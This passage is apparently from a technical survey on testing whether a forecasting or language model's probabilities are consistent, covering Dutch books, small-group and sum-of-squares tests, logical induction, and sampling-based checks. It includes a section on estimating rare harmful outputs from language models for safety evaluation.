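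Moshrefi and colleagues accept some inconsistency in their design. They keep a separate book of prices for each set of events, but each book also uses the information in the books for smaller sets within its own. The computation needed to quote a price depends only on the number of events in the bet, $m$, and grows as $4^m$. A pair takes 16 units of work and 13 events take about 67 million, and a limit of 13 events covers 87% of Kalshi's trades. In a replay of 83 basketball games, completely separate books lost $174,050, while their design earned $31.

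Inconsistency can return under their pricing rule when a price changes in one market. Suppose A and B each trade at 50%, and the joint market gives 40% to both, 40% to neither and 10% to each alone. A trader then raises A to 80% in its own market. The joint market updates to 64% for "both" and 4% for "B without A", which puts B at 68%. But B's own market still shows 50%, so a trader can buy B there and sell "both" and "B without A" in the joint market for more.

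Papireddygari and colleagues restrict the bets instead. Their market maker has a maximum loss that doesn't grow with the number of outcomes, but computing its exact prices is also #P-hard. They can approximate its cost function quickly if traders bet only on whether a single number, such as a share price, falls within a given range. For bets on pairs of events, their method must find the outcome on which the market maker would owe the most, which is a weighted MaxSAT problem, and count how many outcomes tie for that maximum. Their fallback for harder cases can be wrong by a factor of 64.

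### Choosing where to search next

Testers of language models can choose the next constraint to check in several ways. Using templates takes the least work. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses three, for reworded questions, complements and chains of six nested events. Templates also show which relation fails. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten relations from Paleka and colleagues to a forecasting model before and after training. The overall measure of guaranteed profit fell by 15% after training, but consistency improved by 75% on conjunctions and got worse on negation. Each violation gives a valid lower bound on the model's inconsistency, though no list of templates catches every contradiction.

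A solver can search for the most violated constraint of any form. It is the only one of these methods that can prove no violations are left, but it can take exponential time to finish. Kroer and colleagues therefore apply fast linear rules first and call the solver on what remains. Dudík and colleagues compromise with clique rules, which have a fixed form but are too numerous to list, so a search picks the most violated one.

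A learned adversary is a model trained to find profitable bets. Dragonevskiy built one that found them without a list of templates, mainly for use in training other models. Unlike the other two methods, it can learn to concentrate on the kinds of question where a model often goes wrong. If it finds nothing, that doesn't show the model is consistent, because the adversary may be weak. The bets it does find are easier to trust, because a solver can check each proposed book of bets by searching for its worst world, and that search is short when the book involves only a few events.

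## Testing small groups of events and what that misses

A tester who needs a definite result in a predictable time can avoid these searches by picking a small number $k$ and checking every group of $k$ events. Each group has at most $2^k$ worlds, so a small linear program can determine whether its probabilities are consistent. Probabilities that pass in every group are locally consistent, but they may still contradict each other across the full set of events.

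### Separate groups and groups that agree

The simplest version checks each group on its own. For each group, the tester uses only the answers and declared relations whose events all belong to it, and computes the guaranteed profit. The tester then reports the largest profit found. Dragonevskiy proves that a bettor whose bets must all fall within one group can't guarantee more than this. The figure never falls as the group size $k$ grows, and it equals the full guaranteed profit once a group can hold every event. A positive figure therefore shows that a Dutch book exists, but a figure of zero doesn't rule out one that needs a larger group.

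The stricter version looks for distributions for all the groups at once and requires that whenever two groups share events, both distributions give those events the same joint probabilities. *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover within a Factor 2-ε* (2015) states this condition formally. This is the Sherali-Adams hierarchy, which Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams introduced in 1990. Each increase in $k$ makes the test at least as strict as before. Dragonevskiy calls the version that checks each group separately "Sherali-Adams-style", but it can give different results from the stricter version.

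Suppose a model gives 50% to each of four events, A, B, C and D. It is also certain that A and C will have the same outcome, as will B and C, and A and D, but that B and D will have opposite outcomes. The tester never asks about A and B together. Testing each group of three events separately finds no inconsistency, even though the answers about A, B and C imply that A and B have the same outcome and the answers about A, B and D imply that they have opposite outcomes. The Sherali-Adams test with $k = 3$ rejects the answers because it requires both groups to have the same joint distribution for A and B.

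The same contradiction can be written as a Dutch book. Let $[X \ne Y]$ be 1 if X and Y have different outcomes and 0 if they have the same one. In every world,

$$[A \ne B] \le [A \ne C] + [C \ne B] \qquad \text{and} \qquad [B \ne D] \le [A \ne B] + [A \ne D].$$

Adding these cancels $[A \ne B]$ and leaves

$$[B \ne D] \le [A \ne C] + [C \ne B] + [A \ne D].$$

The model gives the left side a probability of 1 and each term on the right a probability of 0. Suppose a bettor sells a ticket on "B and D differ" and buys one on each of the other three differences, with a stake of 1/4 on each ticket. The bettor then makes at least 1/4 in every world. No bet on A and B is needed, because that term appears only in the proof. By linear programming duality, every contradiction that the Sherali-Adams test finds has a proof like this, a sum of facts about at most $k$ events each. Such a Dutch book is quick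 to check even if there are 300 events.

For 100 events, the work grows as follows.

| $k$ | Groups | Worlds per group | Unknowns in the Sherali-Adams program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 | 166,750 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 16 | 4,087,975 |

The separate version needs one tiny program per group, and a tester can run these in parallel. The Sherali-Adams version is a single program. It has one unknown for each set of up to $k$ events (the probability that they all happen) and one inequality for each world of each group, or about 63 million inequalities at $k = 4$. For any fixed $k$, the size is polynomial in the number of events, as *Subexponential LPs Approximate Max-Cut* (2019) notes, but the exponent grows with $k$. At $k = 10$ there are 17 trillion groups.

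### When small groups are enough

For some sets of questions, the answers are guaranteed to be consistent if the small groups agree on the events they share. The simplest case is a chain, where the tester asks only about each event and the next one. Suppose the tester keeps the earlier probabilities for a drought and a rise in the price of wheat, and adds a rise in the price of bread. The model gives 36% to wheat and bread both rising, 9% to wheat alone, 11% to bread alone and 44% to neither. The answers for both pairs of events give a rise in wheat a probability of 45%, so they agree on the event they share.

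A joint distribution then follows from one formula:

$$P(a, b, c) = \frac{P(a, b)\,P(b, c)}{P(b)}.$$

Here bread rises with probability 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8 if wheat does and 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.2 if it doesn't.

| Drought | Wheat rises | Bread rises | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
| yes | no | no | 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 |
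| no | yes | yes | 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168 |
| no | yes | no | 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042 |
| no | no | yes | 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098 |
| no | no | no | 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392 |

The weights add up to 1 and reproduce both pairs of answers. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), on a related problem in quantum physics, calls this step "gluing" distributions along what they share. Many other joint distributions may fit the same answers, but Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) show in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* that this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it links drought and bread only through wheat. A tester can glue on more events in the same way. For a chain of 300 events, the tester can therefore check 299 pairs, with four worlds each, instead of a table of $2^{300}$ worlds, and the result is exact.

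Nikolai Vorob'ev found the general condition in 1962 while working on a problem in game theory. Gluing always works if the family of groups is acyclic, meaning that the groups don't overlap in a loop. For every family that isn't acyclic, some distributions agree on all the overlaps but have no joint distribution. Atserias and Kolaitis prove both results in a setting that also covers databases, where researchers found the same condition in 1983, apparently unaware of Vorob'ev's work.

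*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes a procedure for recognising an acyclic family. It crosses out any event that belongs to only one group, drops any group that now lies inside another, and repeats these steps. If everything disappears, the family is acyclic. In the chain, drought belongs only to the first group, so it is crossed out. The first group then contains only wheat, which is also in the second group, so the first group is dropped. The remaining groups disappear in the same way. With the three pairs from A, B and C, the procedure can't start because every event belongs to two groups, which is why the earlier three-event example passes every test on pairs.

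Most sets of questions contain loops, but a tester can often deal with them by using larger groups of events. The tester first makes a graph with a line between two events whenever a question or a declared relation involves both. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more events has a shortcut, a line between two events that aren't neighbours on the loop. If the graph is chordal, distributions for the groups in which every two events are linked always have a joint distribution, as long as they agree where the groups overlap. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) proves this form of Vorob'ev's theorem.

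Adding lines can make any drawing chordal. If the tester adds them so that the largest fully linked group is as small as possible, the treewidth is the size of that group minus one. It is 1 for a chain or a tree, 2 for a single loop, and $n - 1$ for $n$ events that are all linked to each other. A Sherali-Adams test with $k$ equal to the treewidth plus one is therefore exact, and it needs only the groups in the chordal drawing. With 300 events and a treewidth of 10, there are at most 300 groups with 2,048 worlds each, or about 600,000 unknowns. Finding the best lines to add is itself NP-hard, but a poor choice only makes the program larger.

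### An odd loop

Suppose 101 villages stand around a lake, and a model is certain that exactly one of every two neighbouring villages will get a ferry stop. These answers are inconsistent, because stops can't alternate all the way around the lake when the number of villages is odd. But a check that leaves out even one village will miss this. Without that village, the others form a line along which stops can alternate in two ways, and giving each pattern a weight of 50% reproduces all the model's answers about them.

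In any world, the number of neighbouring pairs with exactly one stop is even, so at most 100 of the 101 pairs can have exactly one. For a loop of $n$ events, where $n$ is odd, the answers add up to $n$, but no distribution allows a total above $n - 1$. The smallest repair lowers each answer by $1/n$. For the villages, that changes 100% to about 99.01%, so a tester who allows an error of one percentage point in each answer will pass the model.

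The contradiction is even smaller if the tester asks how likely each village is to get a stop (50%) and how likely each neighbouring pair is to get two (0%). The three-event example is this loop with $n = 3$. The repair is only $1/(4n)$, about a quarter of a percentage point for 101 villages. A consistent model that assigns 49.75% to each village and 0.25% to each pair gives the same answers when rounded to whole percentages, so no test of the rounded answers can tell the two models apart.

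If the answers aren't rounded, the Sherali-Adams test finds the contradiction at $k = 3$ however long the loop is, because a loop has a treewidth of 2. Villages 1 and 2 differ, and so do 2 and 3, so 1 and 3 must match. In the next group, villages 1, 3 and 4, villages 3 and 4 differ, so 1 and 4 must differ too. Continuing through 99 groups of three shows that villages 1 and 101 must match, which contradicts the model's last answer. A tester who checks the groups separately can't use one group's conclusion in the next, and finds nothing until a single group contains the whole loop.

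### Parity relations

Both versions can miss contradictions that involve odd and even totals. Suppose four countries negotiate one treaty between each pair, six in all. A model assigns probability 1 to the first country signing an odd number of treaties, and to each of the other three signing an even number. Every signed treaty has two signatories, so the four totals must add up to an even number, but the model's answers make the sum odd. Each answer concerns three treaties. Leaving out any one treaty removes the two answers that depend on it, and the remaining two are consistent with each other. Atserias and Kolaitis trace this parity principle to a 1968 paper by Tseitin and generalise it to build a contradiction for every family of groups with a loop.

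Random parity statements give much larger contradictions. Each statement is about three of $n$ events chosen at random, and a coin flip decides whether it is "an odd number of these will happen" or "an even number will". The number of statements is a fixed multiple of $n$. Suppose a model is certain of every statement. Each statement has a probability of one half of being true in any particular world, so when there are enough statements, no world makes many more than half of them true. With 300 events and 45,000 statements, the chance that even one world satisfies more than 55% of them is less than one in ten million. If none does, a bettor who sells a ticket on every statement has a guaranteed profit of at least 0.45, compared with about 0.01 for the villages.

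Small-group tests can miss even this. As stated in *Limitations of semidefinite programs for separable states and entangled games* (2016), for every small $\varepsilon$ and every large enough $n$ there is a system in which at most a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the statements can be true together, yet beliefs that are certain of every statement pass all tests of size up to a constant fraction of $n$. The result also covers sum-of-squares tests, which are stricter than Sherali-Adams tests. Grigoriev proved it in 1999 and published it in 2001, and Schoenebeck rediscovered it in 2008, according to *Sum of Squares Lower Bounds from Pairwise Independence* (2015).

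The reason is how parity statements combine. If an odd number of A, B and C will happen, and an odd number of C, D and E will happen, then an even number of A, B, D and E will happen, because C appears in both statements and cancels out. To prove a contradiction, a tester adds statements in this way until no events are left but the total is still odd, which means 0 = 1. *Explicit SoS lower bounds from high-dimensional expanders* (2020) explains that if every such proof includes a statement about at least $w$ events, tests on groups of up to $w/2$ events find nothing.

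In a random system, any small set of statements contains many events that appear in only one of them, and those events can't cancel when the statements are added. The proof starts from single statements and must use a large share of the system to reach a contradiction. Each addition can at most double the number of original statements used, so some step must combine a moderately large set of them. The statement produced at that step involves a constant fraction of all $n$ events.

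Very simple beliefs can pass these checks by giving equal weight, within each small group, to every world that satisfies the statements provable without long intermediate steps. Almost every event then has a probability of 50%. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) uses a similar construction for other kinds of relation, extending distributions along a tree wherever they agree on the events they share. A small piece of a large, sparse system often has no loops, so by Vorob'ev's theorem, distributions within it that agree on their shared events can always be combined into one joint distribution.

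The constant fraction may be tiny, and it depends on the number of statements per event, so the theorem applies to large systems and gives no useful group size for 300 events. *Explicit Lower Bounds Against Ω(n)-Rounds of Sum-of-Squares* (2022) constructs contradictory systems without randomness that also pass tests on groups of up to a constant fraction of the events, although a smaller share of their statements has to be false.

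Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the contradiction quickly. It uses one statement to remove an event from all the other statements, then repeats with the next event. It works even when the intermediate statements involve many events. For 300 events and 45,000 statements, it takes about 4 billion operations on single bits, which a laptop can do in seconds. A tester who increased the group size from 3 to 4 would do far more work and might still find no contradiction.

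However, elimination relies on the model being certain of each statement. If the model gives each statement 99% instead of 100%, the sum of two statements is only guaranteed to hold with a probability of 98%, and after 100 statements the guaranteed probability is zero. In the example above, a bettor can still make at least 0.44, but elimination no longer proves it.

The choice of test also matters in more ordinary cases. If a model gives 10% to each of 20 rival candidates, its answers add up to 200%, but any ten of them add up to 100%. The model therefore passes both versions of the small-group test up to $k = 10$, while adding up all 20 answers shows that they are inconsistent.

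### Pseudo-distributions

A set of beliefs is called a pseudo-distribution if it passes every test up to a given size but doesn't match any real distribution. (In the technical literature, real distributions count as pseudo-distributions too.) The blog post *A different type of pseudo* (2015) explains that it can be pictured as a distribution in which some worlds have negative weight. For the three events that each have a probability of 50% while no two can happen together, each of the three worlds where exactly one event happens gets a weight of 1/2, and the world where none happens gets −1/2. The weights add up to 1 and reproduce all six answers. For any two of the events, every combination has a weight of zero or more, so a tester can detect the negative weight only by looking at all three together.

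Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, use a stricter definition. A pseudo-distribution of degree $\ell$ gives an expected value to every polynomial of degree at most $\ell$ in the events' outcomes. These values must add up as ordinary averages do, with the constant 1 having value 1 and no square having a negative value.

A test based on squares uses only the probabilities of pairs, but it can find a contradiction that checking each pair separately misses. For the three events, the scores $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Each score squared is 1, and the product of any two scores is −1 because the model gives a 100% probability that they differ. The expected value of $(A + B + C)^2$ would then be 3 − 6 = −3, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The test still misses some contradictions.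 For the 101 villages, it would accept a probability of 99.98% for every neighbouring pair, although the highest consistent value is 99.01%.

Barak and Steurer explain that, for a wide class of constraints, either a sum-of-squares proof of degree $\ell$ shows that the constraints contradict each other or a pseudo-distribution of degree $\ell$ satisfies them all, but never both. A reasoner limited to proofs of that degree would therefore never find anything wrong with the pseudo-distribution. Their method for designing algorithms relies on this. They treat the pseudo-distribution as if it were a real distribution, and the conclusion holds as long as every step has a low-degree proof.

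A pseudo-distribution can thus model the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computation. Suppose a large random parity system did have exactly one solution. Every outcome would then follow from the statements, but a reasoner limited to short proofs would still give most events 50%. People are similarly uncertain about distant digits of π that they haven't computed, even though those digits are fixed. Barak's essay *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* calls for a general theory of the inferences such reasoners can make, even when their beliefs are wrong.

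### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner with limited computation that keeps learning. Every day, the reasoner sets prices for tickets on logical and mathematical sentences, such as "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and traders can buy and sell tickets at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list.

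A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day, subject to two limits. First, a computer must be able to write down the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, so traders can do more work as the days pass, but never an exponential amount. Second, the number of tickets they trade must change continuously with the prices. This handles sentences such as "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, it would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must trade nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

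Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's tickets in every world that the theorems proved so far still allow. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's worth never falls below some fixed amount in any of those worlds but can rise without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. The trader's possible loss stops growing once the proof appears, and each new ticket then adds a sure 50 cents. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by giving an algorithm. Each day it merges a growing number of traders into a single "trading firm", then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

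"Logical Induction" also proves that each price settles down in the long run, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices are fully consistent. Every theorem has a price of $1, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before anyone proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run. By day $n$, the inductor eventually gives a probability close to 100% to "The output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2", even if running the program takes far more than $n$ days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if the prices never reflected a pattern that a computer can find in polynomial time, some trader could use it to make money.

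For any margin of error, the prices for a learnable pattern eventually stay within it, but the theory puts no limit on how long that takes. Even a million Dutch books don't violate the standard, because exploitation requires unlimited gains. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with 100% for every sentence and its negation, the result would still be a logical inductor. So no finite set of answers can show whether a language model meets the standard.

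No program can calculate a deadline for every sentence. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price must exceed the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. The computer could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking for a price that is too low after its deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems in theories that can describe computer programs, so no program can calculate the deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

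### Whether protection from limited bettors is enough

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books. They have good reason to weaken it, because the full rule counts ordinary ignorance of logical facts as inconsistency. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Dragonevskiy's stronger claim, that any reasoner with limited computation can only be consistent up to some group size, doesn't follow from the NP-hardness of full consistency. NP-hardness concerns checking an arbitrary list of probabilities, and producing a consistent list can be easy. For example, a reasoner that treats all events as independent, or links them only in a chain, can express less but can answer many questions quickly without contradicting itself.

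The protection from the weaker standard also depends on which bettors it covers. Bettors confined to small groups of events can't exploit the random parity beliefs, but a bettor who uses Gaussian elimination can. Logical induction also protects against that bettor, because elimination takes polynomial time, but we don't know how soon that protection begins. Small-group tests measure how exploitable the AI's current answers are, but only by a narrow class of bets.

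A model can also pass small-group tests by being certain of one complete set of outcomes, even if that set is wrong. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a median inconsistency of only 0.0001, was close to certain on nearly every item. SmolLM3-3B, another small model, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as a well-informed forecaster would be.

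The weaker standard is therefore reasonable for contradictions that take a great deal of computation to find, but too lenient for those that a tester misses only by choosing the wrong groups. Limited computation shouldn't excuse a model that gives 20 rival candidates probabilities adding up to 200%. It is a much better excuse for the noisy parity statements, because the model couldn't have found the problem by checking small groups or by elimination either.

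## Testing by random sampling

A tester who can ask the model any question can draw questions at random instead of working from a fixed list of answers. If the sampled answers show no inconsistency, the tester can put a statistical bound on how much the model could still have.

### Splitting a case in two

Suppose the model will give a probability for any case, where a case fixes the outcomes of some events and leaves the rest open. "There is a drought and wheat prices rise" is a case, however many other events there are. Any open event A splits a case $s$ into two sub-cases, and consistent probabilities must satisfy

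$$P(s) = P(s \text{ and } A) + P(s \text{ and not } A).$$

Consistency requires only that these equations hold, that no answer is negative, and that the case with nothing fixed gets a probability of 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves this for an infinite list of logical sentences. For a finite number of events, a short induction proves it by showing that each case's probability equals the total probability of the worlds it contains.

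The claim holds for a case with no open events, because that case is a single world. Suppose it holds for every case with $k$ open events. Splitting a case with $k + 1$ open events gives two sub-cases with $k$ each. Each sub-case's probability is the total for its own worlds, and together those are the worlds of the original case, so by the equation the claim also holds for $k + 1$ open events. For the case with nothing fixed, the claim means that the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1, so they form a distribution that reproduces every answer. If there are declared relations, every world that breaks one must also get a probability of 0.

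One failed equation is a short proof of inconsistency. If a model gives 0.30 to a case but 0.20 and 0.16 to its sub-cases, a bettor can buy a ticket on the case and sell one on each sub-case, with each ticket paying 1/3 if it wins. The payouts cancel in every world, and the bettor keeps 0.02. To pass, a model must satisfy every equation. With a fixed list of answers, consistency, rather than inconsistency, always has a short proof. Here a proof of consistency may need exponentially many worlds, because there are exponentially many answers.

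If the tester splits the cases on $n$ events in a fixed order, the resulting tree has $2^n - 1$ equations, which is 1,048,575 for twenty events.

### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a tester draws $m$ equations at random and all of them hold. If a share $f$ of all the equations fails, the chance of this result is $(1 - f)^m$, which falls below 5% once $f$ exceeds about $3/m$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below $3/m$, which is 1% after 300 tests without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

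The limit on the failing share is correct but can be nearly useless. Suppose a model gives 60% to a drought and 60% to no drought, and every equation below that first split holds. The probabilities of the worlds then add up to 1.2 instead of 1. But only one of the 1,048,575 equations fails, so the failing share is far below 1%, and 300 random tests will almost certainly find nothing. Uniform sampling is bad at finding such errors because half of all the equations are at the bottom of the tree, where 19 of the 20 outcomes are already fixed.

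The tester can instead sample whole paths, starting at the top, checking the first equation, moving to one of its two sub-cases, and repeating this down to a single world. With 20 events, a path takes 40 questions, so the 900 questions needed to check 300 separate equations are enough for 22 paths. If the tester chooses each sub-case by flipping a fair coin, the chances of finding a single failed equation are as follows.

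| Where the failure is | Equations at that level | Found by 300 uniform tests | Found by 22 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.03% | 100% |
| Sixth level | 32 | 0.03% | 50% |
| Bottom | 524,288 | 0.03% | 0.004% |

The tester can also pick each sub-case with a chance proportional to the probability the model gives it. If the model gives 0.30 to a drought and 0.24 to a drought with a price rise, and the equations hold, the tester reaches the second case with a chance of 0.30 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.24. The chance of reaching a case equals the model's probability for it as long as no equation has failed on the way down.

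The walk defines a real distribution over worlds, and the model's answers match it exactly except in cases below a failed equation. If $m$ sampled walks reach no failed equation, then with 95% confidence, fewer than $3/m$ of all walks would reach one.

The model can still be badly inconsistent in cases it considers unlikely. Suppose it gives 1% to a war, 50% to "war and oil prices rise" and 50% to "war and they don't". If paths are sampled using the model's own probabilities, only one in a hundred reaches the war, so finding this failure with 95% probability takes about 300 paths. Fair-coin paths reach the war half the time, so it is worth using both kinds. Choosing a new random order of events for each path also tests cases that a single order would miss, such as "event 5 happens" with nothing else fixed.

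Real answers are rounded, so the tester has to allow small gaps, and these accumulate. If each equation may be off by 0.001, the probabilities of the 1,024 cases ten levels down can add up to more than 2 instead of 1. Allowing 1% of each case's own probability keeps the total below 1.11 after ten levels, but it could reach almost 20 after 300.

### Sampling whole worlds

Some models can produce complete worlds at random, such as a simulator that plays out an election in every state. The tester can then estimate any marginal by counting how often the event happens. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples that keeps the error within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

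$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating one marginal to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,450 samples, whether there are 3 events or 300. The same samples can be used to estimate many marginals, and the number needed grows slowly. About 47,000 samples are enough to get 300 marginals within 0.01 all at once, and about 87,500 are enough for a million. The estimates are consistent with each other because they all come from the same collection of worlds. Sampling also avoids computing the marginals exactly, which is hard.

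These estimates describe how the model samples, so they may differ from the probabilities it states, as they would for GPT-4o's 70/30 split.

An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for an event with a probability of one in a million. Having a 95% chance of seeing such an event at least once takes about 3 million samples, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 million. Conditional probabilities also require many samples when the condition is rare, because the tester has to discard every world where the condition fails. If it holds in one world in a million, keeping 18,450 worlds requires more than 18 billion draws.

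### Estimating rare outputs

Developers face this problem when they estimate how often a language model will produce something dangerous. Their methods can also help a tester who estimates rare events by sampling worlds, even though the developers aren't checking consistency.

A few samples can be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

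Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing from a different model that produces the event more often. If $p$ is the target model's probability for an output, $q$ is the other model's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

Suppose the target model produces harmful outputs 0.01% of the time and the other model produces them 10% of the time, or 1,000 times as often. Among 500 samples from the other model, about 50 are harmful. If each counts for 1/1,000, the estimate is 50/1,000/500, or 0.01%. 500 samples from the target model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when the event is rare enough, the estimate from sampling the target model directly will almost certainly be zero.

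Angell and colleagues make their unsafe model by adding a vector to the target's internal activity to push it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 10^-4. The method needs access to the model's internals. It can also fail without warning. If the unsafe model almost never produces some kind of harm that the target does, the estimate will usually be too low.

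Weighted ensemble sampling draws only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. They copy texts in small groups and drop some from large ones, so that about the same number continue from each group, and adjust the texts' weights to keep each group's total unchanged. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, but a bad grouping makes it very noisy.

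They tested this on a small story-writing model that wrote a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10^-5. The best grouping, based on the model's internal activity early in the text and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and with random groups 91% of runs returned zero. Even with the best grouping, estimates from runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10^-5, larger than the probability itself. They report that the average of 40 such runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but that value comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

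The true value is even harder to find for rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token, with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-5. The reference values took 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) samples, in which an event with a probability of 10^-9 is expected only about four times. Importance sampling over input texts often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An earlier method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high. The paper's new method was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor who mainly fears missing a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

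Sampling may eventually be unnecessary. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer. For the same amount of computation, this method beats sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grows as events get rarer. So far it works on untrained networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, which are very different from a trained language model.

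### Testing a distribution by fixing some outcomes

A tester may want to know whether a model's samples follow a whole distribution, instead of checking one event at a time. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of worlds.

Testing with ordinary samples is infeasible when there are many events. With $n$ events, a sampler that produces only a randomly chosen half of the joint outcomes looks uniform over all of them until its samples start to repeat, which takes about $2^{n/2}$ draws. Theorists therefore assume stronger access, called subcube conditioning, in which the tester fixes the outcomes of any events it chooses and the sampler draws the rest from the correct conditional distribution.

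Suppose a sampler always returns one of two opposite worlds, each half the time. Every event then happens 50% of the time, as it would under a uniform distribution. But once the tester fixes one event, all the others are settled. Canonne, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning*, turn this into a general test. The tester draws a world, keeps the outcomes of a random set of events, resamples the others and looks for events that now lean one way. They prove that if a sampler is far from uniform, either such leanings show up or the remaining distribution is still far from uniform, and the tester can repeat the step with fewer events. The number of queries grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. (*Uniformity Testing over Hypergrids with Subcube Conditioning* (2023) extends the approach to events with more than two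 outcomes.)

A test for exact uniformity may reject a sampler that is very slightly off, as any real one will be. A tolerant test must accept samplers that are close enough, which takes more work, as *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) explains. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) gives a tolerant test for comparing two unknown samplers that fixes only the first few events in a given order. It estimates the probability of a world by multiplying the conditional probabilities of each event's outcome given the earlier ones. It estimates each conditional probability by counting how many draws it takes to get the required outcome a set number of times. The number of queries grows as $n^3$ for $n$ events and as the fifth power of the precision, which means trillions of queries for 300 events.

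Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, reduce this greatly. They draw worlds from an equal mixture of the two distributions, $\pi$ and $\mu$, and average

$$\frac{|\pi(x) - \mu(x)|}{\pi(x) + \mu(x)}.$$

The average equals the total variation distance. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the number of worlds needed doesn't depend on $n$. Finding $\pi(x)$ and $\mu(x)$ takes most of the work, and the number of queries required depends heavily on the tester's access. Here are the query counts for 300 yes-or-no events and a precision of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

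| What the tester can do | Task | Growth | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw whole worlds | Test uniformity | $2^{n/2}/\varepsilon^2$ | 10^47 |
| Fix any events and draw the rest | Test uniformity | $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,700 |
| Fix the first events and draw the next | Measure distance | $2n^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 18 million |
| Fix the first events and read the next one's exact probability | Measure distance | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 30,000 |

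In practice, the probabilities that a language model's server returns vary slightly from call to call. Price and colleagues allow for this, and errors of 3% would raise the last figure only to about 38,000. Their immediate aim is to check whether two companies that claim to run the same model really do, but a tester could also use the method to compare the worlds a model samples with the probabilities it gives.

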